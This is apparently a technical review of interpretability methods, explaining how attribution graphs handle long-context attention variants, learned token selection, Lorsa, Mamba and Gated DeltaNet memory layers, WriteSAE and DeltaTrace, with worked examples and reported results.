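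In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) measured how well such features match properties of sound. They trained autoencoders on the internal vectors of several audio compression systems, then trained linear classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the features. The classifiers identified the right pitch out of 66 with 75% to 87% accuracy. Timbre, approximated by the share of a sound's energy at high frequencies, was harder to predict, with 17% to 46% accuracy over 20 categories. Accuracy for loudness was 56% to 63% in EnCodec and 17% to 49% in the other systems.

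One of the systems they studied is WavTokenizer, which also supplies the audio codes for Apertus 1.5. A researcher tracing Apertus 1.5 could therefore use their method to label an audio token in the graph with its approximate pitch, but labels for loudness and timbre would be less reliable. A reader could not tell from any of these properties which word the speaker said.

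## What do long-context attention variants change?

Because circuit tracing freezes attention patterns, its graphs don't show why a model attends to one token and not another. This gap matters more as prompts get longer and developers adopt attention variants that handle them with less computation.

Every attention head does two jobs. Its queries and keys determine where a token looks, and its values and outputs determine what the token copies from there. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output of one head at token $t$ is

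$$o_t = \sum_{s\le t} A_{t,s}\,W_OW_V\,x_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_s}}{\sum_{u\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_u}}$$

where $x_s$ is the vector at token $s$, $q_t = W_Qx_t$ is the query and $k_s = W_Kx_s$ is the key. Researchers call the copying half the OV circuit and the looking half the QK circuit. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include the OV circuit but not the QK circuit.

### Which variants still leave a linear path?

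An ordinary attention head is linear once its pattern $A$ is frozen. Current open models change how they compute the pattern or what they store for each earlier token. Freezing can make all the variants below linear on one prompt, but some require freezing more than the pattern.

| Variant | Example | What researchers must freeze | What the graph leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Gemma 4 | The attention pattern | The QK circuit, as in ordinary attention |
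| Keys that double as values | Gemma 4, global layers | The attention pattern | The QK circuit |
| Compressed latent keys and values | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The pattern and any normalisation of the compressed vectors | The QK circuit |
| Output gate | Qwen3-Next | The pattern and the gate | The QK circuit and what set the gate |
| Merged tokens | DeepSeek-V4 | The pattern and any merging weights that depend on the input | The QK circuit and the reasons for those weights |
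| Learned selection | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 | The pattern and the set of selected tokens | The QK circuit, the reasons for the selection, and any influence of the rejected tokens |

Sliding windows limit the routes that information can take, but they add no hidden decision to trace, because only a token's position determines whether it is in reach. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers, of which 50 see only the last 1,024 tokens and 10 see the whole prompt. A feature 5,000 tokens back can reach the last token in one step only through one of those 10 layers. Otherwise, its information must pass through at least five window layers in turn.

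Attention windows also complicate experiments that delete text from a prompt, because the remaining tokens may move closer together and enter one another's windows. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) describes this effect in Gemma 4 12B when software packs the retained parts of a conversation into adjacent slots. The researchers instead kept every token at its original position for conversations of up to 66,000 tokens.

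In each global layer of Gemma 4 31B, 32 query heads share four sets of keys and values. The keys and values are identical apart from position encoding, which may make these layers easier to trace than ordinary ones. An ordinary head can attend to a token because of a feature that it doesn't copy. In these layers, anything that contributes to the key is also in the value, so the head copies it, although later layers may not use it.

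Compressed latent attention stores a short vector for each token instead of full keys and values. It suits circuit tracing because the output is still a weighted sum of one latent value vector per token, as the formula in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shows. Output gates multiply a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the input. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that such gates average about 0.12, so a graph that ignored them would greatly overstate many edges.

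Compressed Sparse Attention in *DeepSeek-V4* also merges the keys and values of every few tokens in the prompt into one entry before selecting which entries to attend to. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash select 512 entries and 20 read a memory compressed 128 to 1.

Merging tokens makes each one hard to see in a graph. If an entry is a plain average of 128 tokens and receives an attention weight of 0.5, each token passes on only about 0.004 of its value. Pruning could then remove every token in a passage even though the passage as a whole mattered, so it would be better to group features by entry first. Interventions also become less precise. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that the compressed entries depend on the sequence that produced them, so changing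 one token changes an entry that it shares with its neighbours.

### Learned selection is a second hard choice

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects tokens with an indexer, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. *AttentionIndex* (2026) gives the indexer's score for an earlier token $s$ at the current token $t$ as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

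where $j$ runs over a few indexer heads. The weights $w_{t,j}$ and indexer queries $q^I_{t,j}$ come from token $t$, and the indexer key $k^I_s$ comes from token $s$. The $k$ highest-scoring tokens go on to the main attention. In DeepSeek-V3.2, $k$ is 2,048, according to *IndexCache* (2026).

The indexer makes a top-k choice among tokens, much as a router does among experts, so the output can jump when two tokens swap places at the cutoff. A router uses the same scores to select experts and to weight them, so a new expert enters with the gate weight of the one it displaces. The indexer's scores only select tokens and don't set their attention weights, so a barely selected token can take most of the attention.

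Suppose an indexer keeps two of three tokens. It selects A and B, and C falls just below the cut-off. The main attention would score A, B and C as 1, 0 and 3, and their values are 2, 0 and 10. With A and B selected, the head outputs 1.46. If a tiny change puts C ahead of B, C gets 88% of the attention and the output becomes 9.05. A graph made before the swap has no edge from C and doesn't show that C was close to being selected.

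Such large jumps are probably rare. *IndexCache* reports that developers train the indexer to imitate its layer's full attention distribution, so the main attention should usually mostly ignore a token near the cut-off. With 2,048 tokens selected, most of them also have little weight. However, the training target combines all the heads in a layer, and the heads share one selected set, so a token that only one head needs could be left out in favor of tokens that many heads use a little.

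Small switches in which tokens are selected should be very common, though. In a 100,000-token prompt, the selection stays the same only while each of the 2,048 chosen tokens outscores each of the other 97,952, which is about 200 million comparisons. A router that picks 8 of 128 experts has only 960. Repeating Xu and colleagues' experiment on token selection instead of experts, first letting later choices change and then holding them fixed, would show how much these switches matter in total.

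As with expert routing, derivatives do not capture these switches. According to *IndexCache*, the indexer learns from the imitation target on a separate computational graph, so gradients of the model's prediction loss do not pass through its choices during training. Even if a method let derivatives flow through the attention weights, they would have no path from a feature to the selection.

The omission matters most when the model makes a mistake. If the indexer in every layer fails to select the clause that answers a question, no edges lead from that clause's features to the answer. Pruning then removes those features from the graph, and the reader sees only the passages that the model used.

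A layer can also use positions that another layer selected. *IndexCache* speeds up sparse attention by reusing one layer's selected positions in others, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a similar design. An explanation would then have to start from the query in the layer that made the selection. The selection can also depend on the software used to run the model. *AttentionIndex* describes faster methods that recover only part of the exact top $k$, so rerunning a model with different software could produce a different selection and therefore a different graph.

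### Why the gap matters more in long prompts

If a model is asked when a 100,000-token contract ends, and the contract contains forty dates, a frozen graph would show a head copying the right date to the answer. Distinguishing that date from the other thirty-nine is harder than copying it, and much of that selection happens in the queries and keys.

With softmax attention, a token needs a higher score to stand out in a longer prompt. If every other token has a score of 0, a token gets half of the attention when its score equals the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens. That is 2.2 in a ten-token prompt and 11.5 in a 100,000-token prompt. If an indexer first narrows the prompt to 2,048 tokens, the required score is only 7.6, because the indexer has done part of the search. The graph leaves out both the indexer's selection and the attention scoring.

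The graph also becomes too large to manage. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token, so a 100,000-token prompt would have about 10 million feature nodes before pruning. Hanna and Ameisen set a limit of 7,500 features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. That limit would cover less than 0.1% of the 10 million features, and the edges from all 10 million to those 7,500 would still come to 75 billion numbers, or about 300 gigabytes at four bytes each.

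Sparse attention reduces the number of edges in the graph but not the number of nodes. In a 100,000-token prompt, a head that selects 2,048 tokens connects each token to about 2% of the prompt, and a head with a 1,024-token window connects each token to about 1%.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add part of the QK circuit to attribution graphs. An attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors, and each vector is a sum of features plus a bias and an error term. Multiplying out the sums gives

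$$q_t\cdot k_s = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,a_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_j\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the components at the token that looks and $j$ over those at the token it looks at. Each component has an activation $a$ (1 for the bias and error terms) and a vector $v$. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and their vectors interact with a strength of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature would remove all 3, so the credit belongs to the pair.

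Researchers need to know which heads matter for a given edge. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a signal can take about 39 million routes through the heads between two transcoder features five layers apart, including routes that skip layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each route along an edge then passes through at most one head, so they can calculate each head's share of the edge, which they call its head loading. However, edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

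In the "Aunt Sally" example, this method shows something the original graph did not, which is that the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the important heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. They had to edit 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensated for the edits.

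For the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", the researchers expected the model to work out the right colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would miss this mechanism, because the two cases differ mainly in which heads copy information from "banana".

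These interventions are good evidence for the individual examples, but Kamath and colleagues do not measure how often such explanations are right. The method also explains one score at a time, while attention depends on competition between tokens. A reader can see why the answer's token scored highly, but must search by hand for why others scored lower. In a long prompt, that search would be very large. With 100 features per token, each score has 10,000 feature pairs, so one head attending from one token to 100,000 others would have a billion.

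Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a smaller description of query-key interactions that doesn't require sparse autoencoders. They divide the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable, low-dimensional subspaces. A token gets a high attention score when its key aligns with the query in one of these subspaces.

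### Replacing the attention layer itself

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, does for attention what a transcoder does for a feed-forward layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a large set of simple heads to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Each simple head reads one direction from earlier tokens and writes one direction, so its activation is a single number,

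$$z_t = \sum_{s\le t} A_{t,s}\,(w_v\cdot x_s)$$

and each term shows how much one earlier token contributed. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues replace 32 heads with about 32,000 simple ones, of which the 128 strongest are active on each token.

The simple heads are often more specific than the originals. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about half of the simple heads come mainly from one original head, and the rest each combine several. A graph built from the original heads would split each combined function across several nodes.

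He et al. also scored how well a language model could describe the simple heads in Lorsa and the features in sparse autoencoders. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

In one test of three versions with different starting weights, Lorsa left 11.2% to 12.4% of the variance unexplained. The version that kept the original queries and keys fixed did worse than the two that could learn their own. He et al. take this as a sign that the learned queries and keys capture something the originals do not. But Lorsa's reason for attending to a token may then differ from the model's, so a researcher would need to check it by intervening on the original heads.

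The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in Complete Replacement Models, which its software package *Llamascopium* dates to February 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that anyone could generate the resulting graphs on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, a small dense model. The graphs have a node for each active Lorsa head and transcoder feature. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a Lorsa node shows the features that contributed most to its attention score, both individually and as query-key feature pairs.

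This is the only one of these methods with a public tool that draws whole graphs, but the release notes do not include a measure of how closely the combined replacement model matches Qwen3-1.7B. Errors in the attention and feed-forward layers can add up. Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders on the residual stream partly because replacing attention layers gave them graphs dominated by error nodes. The extra attention nodes also make long prompts harder to trace. The name of the first layer's dictionary indicates that 64 Lorsa heads are active per token, so a 100,000-token prompt would add 6.4 million nodes in that layer alone.

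Another option is to retrain the model to use fewer attention connections. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained models of up to 7 billion parameters to use only about 0.4% of their attention connections, without increasing their original training loss. Circuits for specific tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. These circuits describe the retrained model, which may not solve a task in the same way as the original. Still, the result shows that a model can do well with very few connections, so most of the connections in an ordinary graph may be unnecessary.

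### Could these methods explain a selector?

Published tests provide little evidence about long-context attention. He et al. adapted Lorsa to rotary position encoding and to heads that share keys and values, but trained it on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, no longer than one Gemma 4 attention window. Kamath et al. describe their method for ordinary attention and say the basic idea extends to all common designs they know of. There may be no published attempt to explain attention in a model with learned selection or merged tokens.

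Pairs of features are the most natural place to start. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) points out that indexer scores and attention scores are both built from products of a query and a key that come from the same layer input. With the ReLU steps and the weights $w_{t,j}$ frozen, researchers could split an indexer's score into feature pairs, as they do with attention scores. Freezing the weights would hide any feature that acts through them.

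As with expert routing, the quantity to explain is a margin, here the token's score minus the score at the cut-off. It would be more informative to compare the passage the model used with a rival passage that a person would consider relevant, such as another date in the contract, than with the token at the cut-off. That token may be an arbitrary word that ranked 2,048th.

Lorsa would need a different change. If its heads could attend to the whole prompt while the model attended to only 2,048 tokens, they might learn to predict the layer's output from tokens the model never used. Researchers could prevent this by limiting the Lorsa heads to the positions that the indexer selected. The graph would then show why the model attended to one selected token over another, but it would still need the indexer's scores to show how the indexer selected those tokens.

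## Can a replacement model be built for layers that carry a memory?

Linear-attention and state-space layers carry information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, so they don't compute an attention pattern for circuit tracing to freeze. But researchers can calculate an implicit one for any prompt from the layers' equations.

### Keep, write and read

At each token, a state-space layer keeps part of its memory, writes something new into it and reads an output from it. For one channel, meaning one entry of the vector that the layer works on, the update is

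$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ the memory and $y_t$ the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, $B_t$ how strongly the layer writes and $C_t$ how it reads. *Mamba* (2023) introduced the best-known layer of this type, in which all three depend on the current token. (The memory of a channel is really a short list of numbers, each with its own $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the layer adds up the results.)

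Suppose the layer's keep, write and read weights are always 0.5, 1 and 2, and the inputs are 1, 3 and 2. The memory goes from 1 to $0.5 \times 1 + 3 = 3.5$ and then to $0.5 \times 3.5 + 2 = 3.75$. The output at the third token is $2 \times 3.75 = 7.5$.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, substituted each step of this recurrence into the next and got a weighted sum over tokens:

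$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t} \Big[C_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}A_k\Big)B_j\Big]\,x_j$$

The bracket is the weight of token $j$ at token $t$. In the example, the three weights account for the whole output.

| Token | Input | Weight at the third token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 |

If a researcher holds $A$, $B$ and $C$ at the values they took on the prompt, these weights play the same role as a frozen attention pattern. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not sum to one. A Mamba layer also has far more of them than an attention layer, because every channel has its own set. There are too many to read directly, but an attribution graph adds them up along each edge.

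The weights fade with distance at a rate that depends on the gates. If the keep gate is 0.5 at every token, a token ten steps back has about a thousandth of its original weight. If the gate is 0.99, a token 100 steps back still has 37%.

### The memory in Gated DeltaNet

Qwen's hybrid models use Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, designed to forget more selectively. The memory of each head is a matrix $S$ that stores values under keys, somewhat like a lookup table whose entries can overlap. Each token changes the memory and then reads it with a query $q_t$:

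$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\,q_t$$

The keep gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything in the memory, and the write gate $\beta_t$ controls how far the layer replaces the value stored at the current key $k_t$ with the new value $v_t$. For example, if $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 0.5$, a stored value of 4 and a new value of 10 give $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$. In this case, values at keys perpendicular to $k_t$ do not change.

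This recurrence unrolls too. The output is $\sum_i w_{t,i}\,v_i$, with

$$w_{t,i} = \beta_i\,k_i^{\top}\Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}\alpha_j\big(I-\beta_j k_j k_j^{\top}\big)\Big]q_t$$

where the factors stand in token order. Each head therefore has one number for every pair of tokens, as an ordinary attention head does. The difference is that the weight of token $i$ depends on the keys and gates of every token between $i$ and $t$.

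Freezing these weights does not make the whole layer linear. The values pass through a SiLU function before the layer writes them, and the layer normalises its output and multiplies it by a further gate. All of these depend on the input. (The layer also runs a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, which is already linear.)

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, dealt with the same obstacles in Mamba. Their method passes a score backwards from the output to the input tokens and is designed to keep its total constant. They found that ordinary gradients fail to do this at the SiLU, the memory and the output gate. They treat the SiLU and the output gate as RelP treats neurons, with a frozen SiLU factor and the half rule, and they hold $A$, $B$ and $C$ constant in the memory. In tests on a 130-million-parameter Mamba and an image model, the token scores then added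 up to nearly the whole output score, and most of the remainder came from bias terms. This is the closest published precedent for a local replacement model of a memory layer.

Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still rank the source tokens poorly. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained small Mamba models to copy text, a task in which the right source token is known for every output. They scored several methods on how well they identified that token, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On the original Mamba design, MambaLRP scored 0.22, the lowest of the methods they tested, and the raw hidden-attention weights scored 0.36. On Mamba-2, the raw weights scored 0.49, while the size of each token's contribution scored 0.86. A token's contribution is its weight times what the token supplied, and an edge in an attribution graph also multiplies these two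 quantities.

MambaLRP freezes the SiLU's factor before Mamba's memory, which gives an exact split between tokens on a single prompt without retraining. Pitorro and Treviso regard this SiLU as an obstacle to an exact split, so they approximate it or retrain the model without it.

### What the frozen gates hide

Suppose the third token in the example set its own keep gate to 0.5, while a neutral token in its place would have kept the whole memory and written nothing. With the neutral token, the memory would have stayed at 3.5 and the output would have been 7. The third token therefore raised the output by only 0.5, but the frozen graph credits it with 4. The missing −3.5 is the effect of its keep gate, which halved the first two tokens' contributions from 1 and 6 to 0.5 and 3. The graph shows only the halved contributions.

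This gap matters most when a model loses information it needed. Yang and colleagues hid a number in long, repetitive text and tested whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could retrieve it. DeltaNet, which has no keep gate, succeeded 98.8% of the time at 8,000 tokens, compared with 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 30.4% for Mamba-2. Yang and colleagues attribute Mamba-2's result to a memory that fades too fast. A frozen graph of one of Mamba-2's wrong answers would have almost no edge from the hidden number and would not show which later tokens had erased it.

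The gates should be easier to explain than an attention pattern. Gated DeltaNet computes its keep and write gates by applying a linear projection to the current token's vector, then a fixed function. The projection's output splits into one term per earlier feature, as a router score does. A graph could therefore include a node for a keep gate, with exact edges into it, and a reader might find that a "new paragraph" feature had cleared the memory. Keys and queries are harder to explain because their effect depends on how well two tokens' vectors match.

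### Where would the transcoder go?

Freezing handles the movement of information between tokens, but a circuit also needs features, and a pure Mamba model has no obvious place for them. *Mamba* merges the memory layer and the feed-forward layer into one block. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Universality* that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the neurons of a feed-forward layer, so a Mamba model has about twice as many blocks as a transformer of similar size.

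Freezing the gates, SiLU factors and normalisation in such a model makes every block linear. The graph would then have no features between the tokens and the answer, only a list of token scores like those MambaLRP produces. To get intermediate nodes, researchers would have to train a sparse network to imitate the whole block, including its memory, much as Lorsa imitates attention layers.

Hybrid models avoid this problem. According to Qwen's model card, a feed-forward network follows each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, whether that layer uses Gated DeltaNet or attention. A transcoder can replace each of those networks in the usual way. The features would be as sparse and readable as in an ordinary transformer only if models with a memory represent concepts similarly, and the evidence on that comes mostly from small models.

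### Do models with a memory learn familiar features?

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which was trained on the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer. Then they ran both models on a million tokens and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

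| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Features of a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Switching to a different architecture therefore reduced feature similarity only a little more than retraining the same one did. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because it has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. For features with more complex meanings, the correlation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8. The same test on neurons found almost no similarity.

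Wang and colleagues also traced induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, and found a circuit in Mamba much like the one in transformers. But Mamba often writes information about a token into its memory one position late, because the short convolution first passes that information to the next position. A researcher who labelled each write in a graph by the token at its position would often be off by one.

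Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a different unit in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They used the hidden-attention weights to combine a layer's memory states into one vector, then looked for the entries that vary most across texts, which they call delta-sensitive subspaces. In Mamba-130M, layer 20 stood out as a bottleneck on a measure of how evenly the model uses its parameters. Multiplying the selected activations in that layer by 5 or 2 raised performance at finding a hidden fact in long text from 84% to 92%. Across seven models and six benchmarks, the average gain was 8.27% without task-specific tuning.

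Sunku Mohan and colleagues conclude that information passes through a small number of dominant subspaces, but their procedure selected 668 of 768, so their intervention amplifies most of the layer. When they disturbed the selected subspaces, perplexity rose by between 46% and 475% on nine kinds of factual question. This shows that the model depends on them, which is unsurprising for 87% of a layer. They also retrained a modified Mamba, but they changed seven things at once, so its better scores cannot confirm that the subspaces are a bottleneck. None of these subspaces has a readable meaning that could label a node in a graph.

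### WriteSAE: a dictionary for the memory

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tried to make the memory readable. A token's write to a Gated DeltaNet memory is a rank-1 matrix, the product of one key vector and one value vector. Young trained a sparse autoencoder on the memory's contents and required each learned unit, or atom, to be a rank-1 matrix too, a constraint that ordinary sparse autoencoders don't have. An atom therefore has the same form as a write and can replace one.

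The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the hybrid family, and 5,000 passages of web text. At each tested position, Young replaced the model's own write with the most active atom, scaled by its activation. He compared the effect on next-token probabilities with the effects of deleting the write and of inserting a random atom. The table gives the median KL divergence from the unedited model, so lower is better.

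| Layer | Positions | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Learned atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Overall, the atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In Mamba-2, where the atoms have a different shape to match that model's writes, the figure was 88.1% of 2,500. But deletion is a low bar, and at layers 1 and 17 the atom still leaves the model's predictions about three quarters as far from the original as deletion does. Building in the rank-1 shape may not be essential. On layer 9, Young took an ordinary autoencoder's most active unit and reduced it to its closest rank-1 matrix, which beat deletion 91.4% of the time, against 91.3% for the purpose-built atom. In Mamba-2, however, the purpose-built version was ahead by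 6.6 percentage points.

A second result is directly relevant to frozen gates. Young predicts how much a small write at one token changes the score of a word at a later token by multiplying three numbers: the product of the keep gates in between, the match between the write and the later query, and the match between the write and the word's output vector. This calculation follows one path through the unrolled recurrence and leaves out the delta rule's erasure. For eight atoms, the prediction explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured effects. In a broader test of 2,000 single edits, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly 84.6% of the time but predicted the size poorly, with a correlation of 0.16.

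The method also gave Young some control over generated text. When he wrote a chosen direction into three consecutive memory positions at three times the normal strength, words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Across all types of target word, the rate rose only from 8.3% to 25.0%, and doubling the strength lowered it to 16.7%.

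Young reports failures that limit the use of atoms as graph nodes. In Qwen3.5-4B, at the layer and head he tested, atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though the dictionary reconstructed the memory more accurately than the 0.8B model's dictionary did. The logit formula also failed there and in Mamba-2. Fewer than 1% of atoms reappeared when he retrained with a different seed, so two researchers could draw graphs of the same prompt with almost no atoms in common.

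With the gates frozen, the memory is already linear, so the graph is exact without atoms. Atoms would make the graph easier to read if a single atom could replace many small edges from earlier tokens with one labelled item, such as a name the model had stored. The 4B result shows that this does not yet work reliably, even at modest size.

### DeltaTrace: scoring input tokens without freezing

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) traces a hybrid model without holding its gates fixed. It measures how much each word in the prompt supports or opposes a response that the model has already given. The method runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens.

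#### The finite-change rule

DeltaTrace has the values from both runs, so it uses the slope of the straight line between them instead of the slope at one point. If $h = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, $h$ rises by 8. The slope at 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of $6 \times 2 = 12$. The slope of the line between the two points is 4, which gives the correct rise of $4 \times 2 = 8$.

When both factors of a product change, the method needs a rule for dividing the product's change between them. Suppose the first factor rises from 2 to 4 and the second from 1 to 3, so the product rises from 2 to 12. The method multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor over the two runs, which assigns $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the first and $2 \times 3 = 6$ to the second, for a total of 10. Changing the first factor before the second would instead assign them 2 and 8, and the reverse order would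 assign them 6 and 4. The method's result is the average of these two, which is a reasonable convention.

For an attention layer with weights $P$ and values $V$, the rule reads

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar V$$

where the bars are averages over the two runs. The second term is what a frozen attention pattern leaves out. It credits tokens for changing where a head looks as well as for supplying what the head copies.

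Gated DeltaNet needs a longer chain of steps, because the value, key, query and both gates can all change at once. Liang and colleagues break each update into small steps that shrink the old memory, read what it holds at the current key, compare that with the new value, write the gated difference and read the result with the query. They apply the product rule in one order, repeat it with the two runs swapped and average the results. The backward pass carries credit back from each read through all the earlier updates of the memory.

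In the worked example, suppose that masking the third token would make the layer keep its whole memory and write nothing. The output would then be 7 instead of 7.5. DeltaTrace gives +4 to what the token wrote and −3.5 to its keep gate, for a total of 0.5, while the frozen graph showed only the 4.

Because every step preserves the total, the token scores always add up to the measured difference. This would be true even if the split were not useful, so Liang and colleagues tested the rankings separately.

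#### Results on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B

The tests covered 1,243 examples in 13 tasks. In six tasks, the model must find two, four or eight facts hidden in long text. In four, it must follow a chain of variable assignments. The others are mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts. Liang and colleagues used three measures. Recall is the share of the known evidence that appears among the highest-ranked tokens. RISE masks tokens in order of rank and measures how quickly the response's probability falls. MAS also checks whether the fall matches the size of the scores. Lower is better for RISE and MAS.

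On Qwen3-8B, which uses ordinary attention, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. It also had the highest recall on all ten tasks with hidden facts or variable chains. On the variable-chain tasks, its recall averaged 87.8%, compared with 76.6% for FlashTrace, an earlier 2026 method.

On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, FlashTrace was the only baseline for DeltaTrace. DeltaTrace had lower RISE on 9 of the 13 tasks, lower MAS on 12, and higher recall on all 11 tasks where recall can be measured. The table shows six of the tasks, with FlashTrace's score first in each pair.

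| Task (Qwen3.5-9B) | Recall | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys | 52.9% / 71.9% | 0.098 / 0.100 | 0.255 / 0.131 |
| Find 8 keys | 10.7% / 14.6% | 0.370 / 0.403 | 0.439 / 0.589 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 22.3% / 26.4% | 0.251 / 0.221 | 0.326 / 0.299 |
| Follow a chain of 10 assignments | 81.9% / 94.2% | 0.154 / 0.156 | 0.231 / 0.204 |
| Questions from HotpotQA | 58.3% / 95.8% | 0.215 / 0.147 | 0.313 / 0.237 |
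| Mathematics problems | not measured | 0.378 / 0.264 | 0.484 / 0.337 |

DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts for 46 HotpotQA questions and FlashTrace for 28, a striking difference, but the test had only 48 questions. Both methods do poorly when the model has to find eight keys, partly because the ranking can use only 10% of the tokens. RISE and MAS somewhat favour DeltaTrace because they mask tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses to define its scores. Recall does not have this bias, so it is better evidence.

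The method is also practical on long inputs. It processes the memory in blocks of 64 tokens, so the extra storage grows linearly with text length. On 16 Qwen3-8B examples it took 11.4 seconds in total, about the same as the fastest version of FlashTrace.

#### Why this is not an attribution graph

DeltaTrace ranks input tokens but doesn't identify intermediate features. For the Dallas prompt, it could show how strongly "Dallas" supports "Austin", but not that the model first computed "Texas". Unlike an attribution graph, which explains a single run, it explains the difference between two runs.

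The two methods could be combined. Liang and colleagues prove that credit is conserved at any complete set of intermediate values between the input and the output. If transcoders and their error terms replaced the feed-forward networks, the backward pass could record each feature's credit on the way to the tokens. The result would include effects on gates and attention patterns, which the frozen graph omits. It would also depend on the masked prompt used as the reference, so changing that prompt could change the circuit.

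### What a feature graph of a hybrid model would need

No one appears to have published a feature-level attribution graph of a hybrid model. The closest work is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which includes neuron graphs for two hybrid Qwen models. None of the open transcoders it surveys is for a hybrid model.

Sparse autoencoders exist for hybrid models. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of four Qwen3.5 models: three dense models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts model 35B-A3B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main open collections and lists transcoders in the Llama and Gemma collections, but only residual-stream autoencoders in Qwen-Scope.

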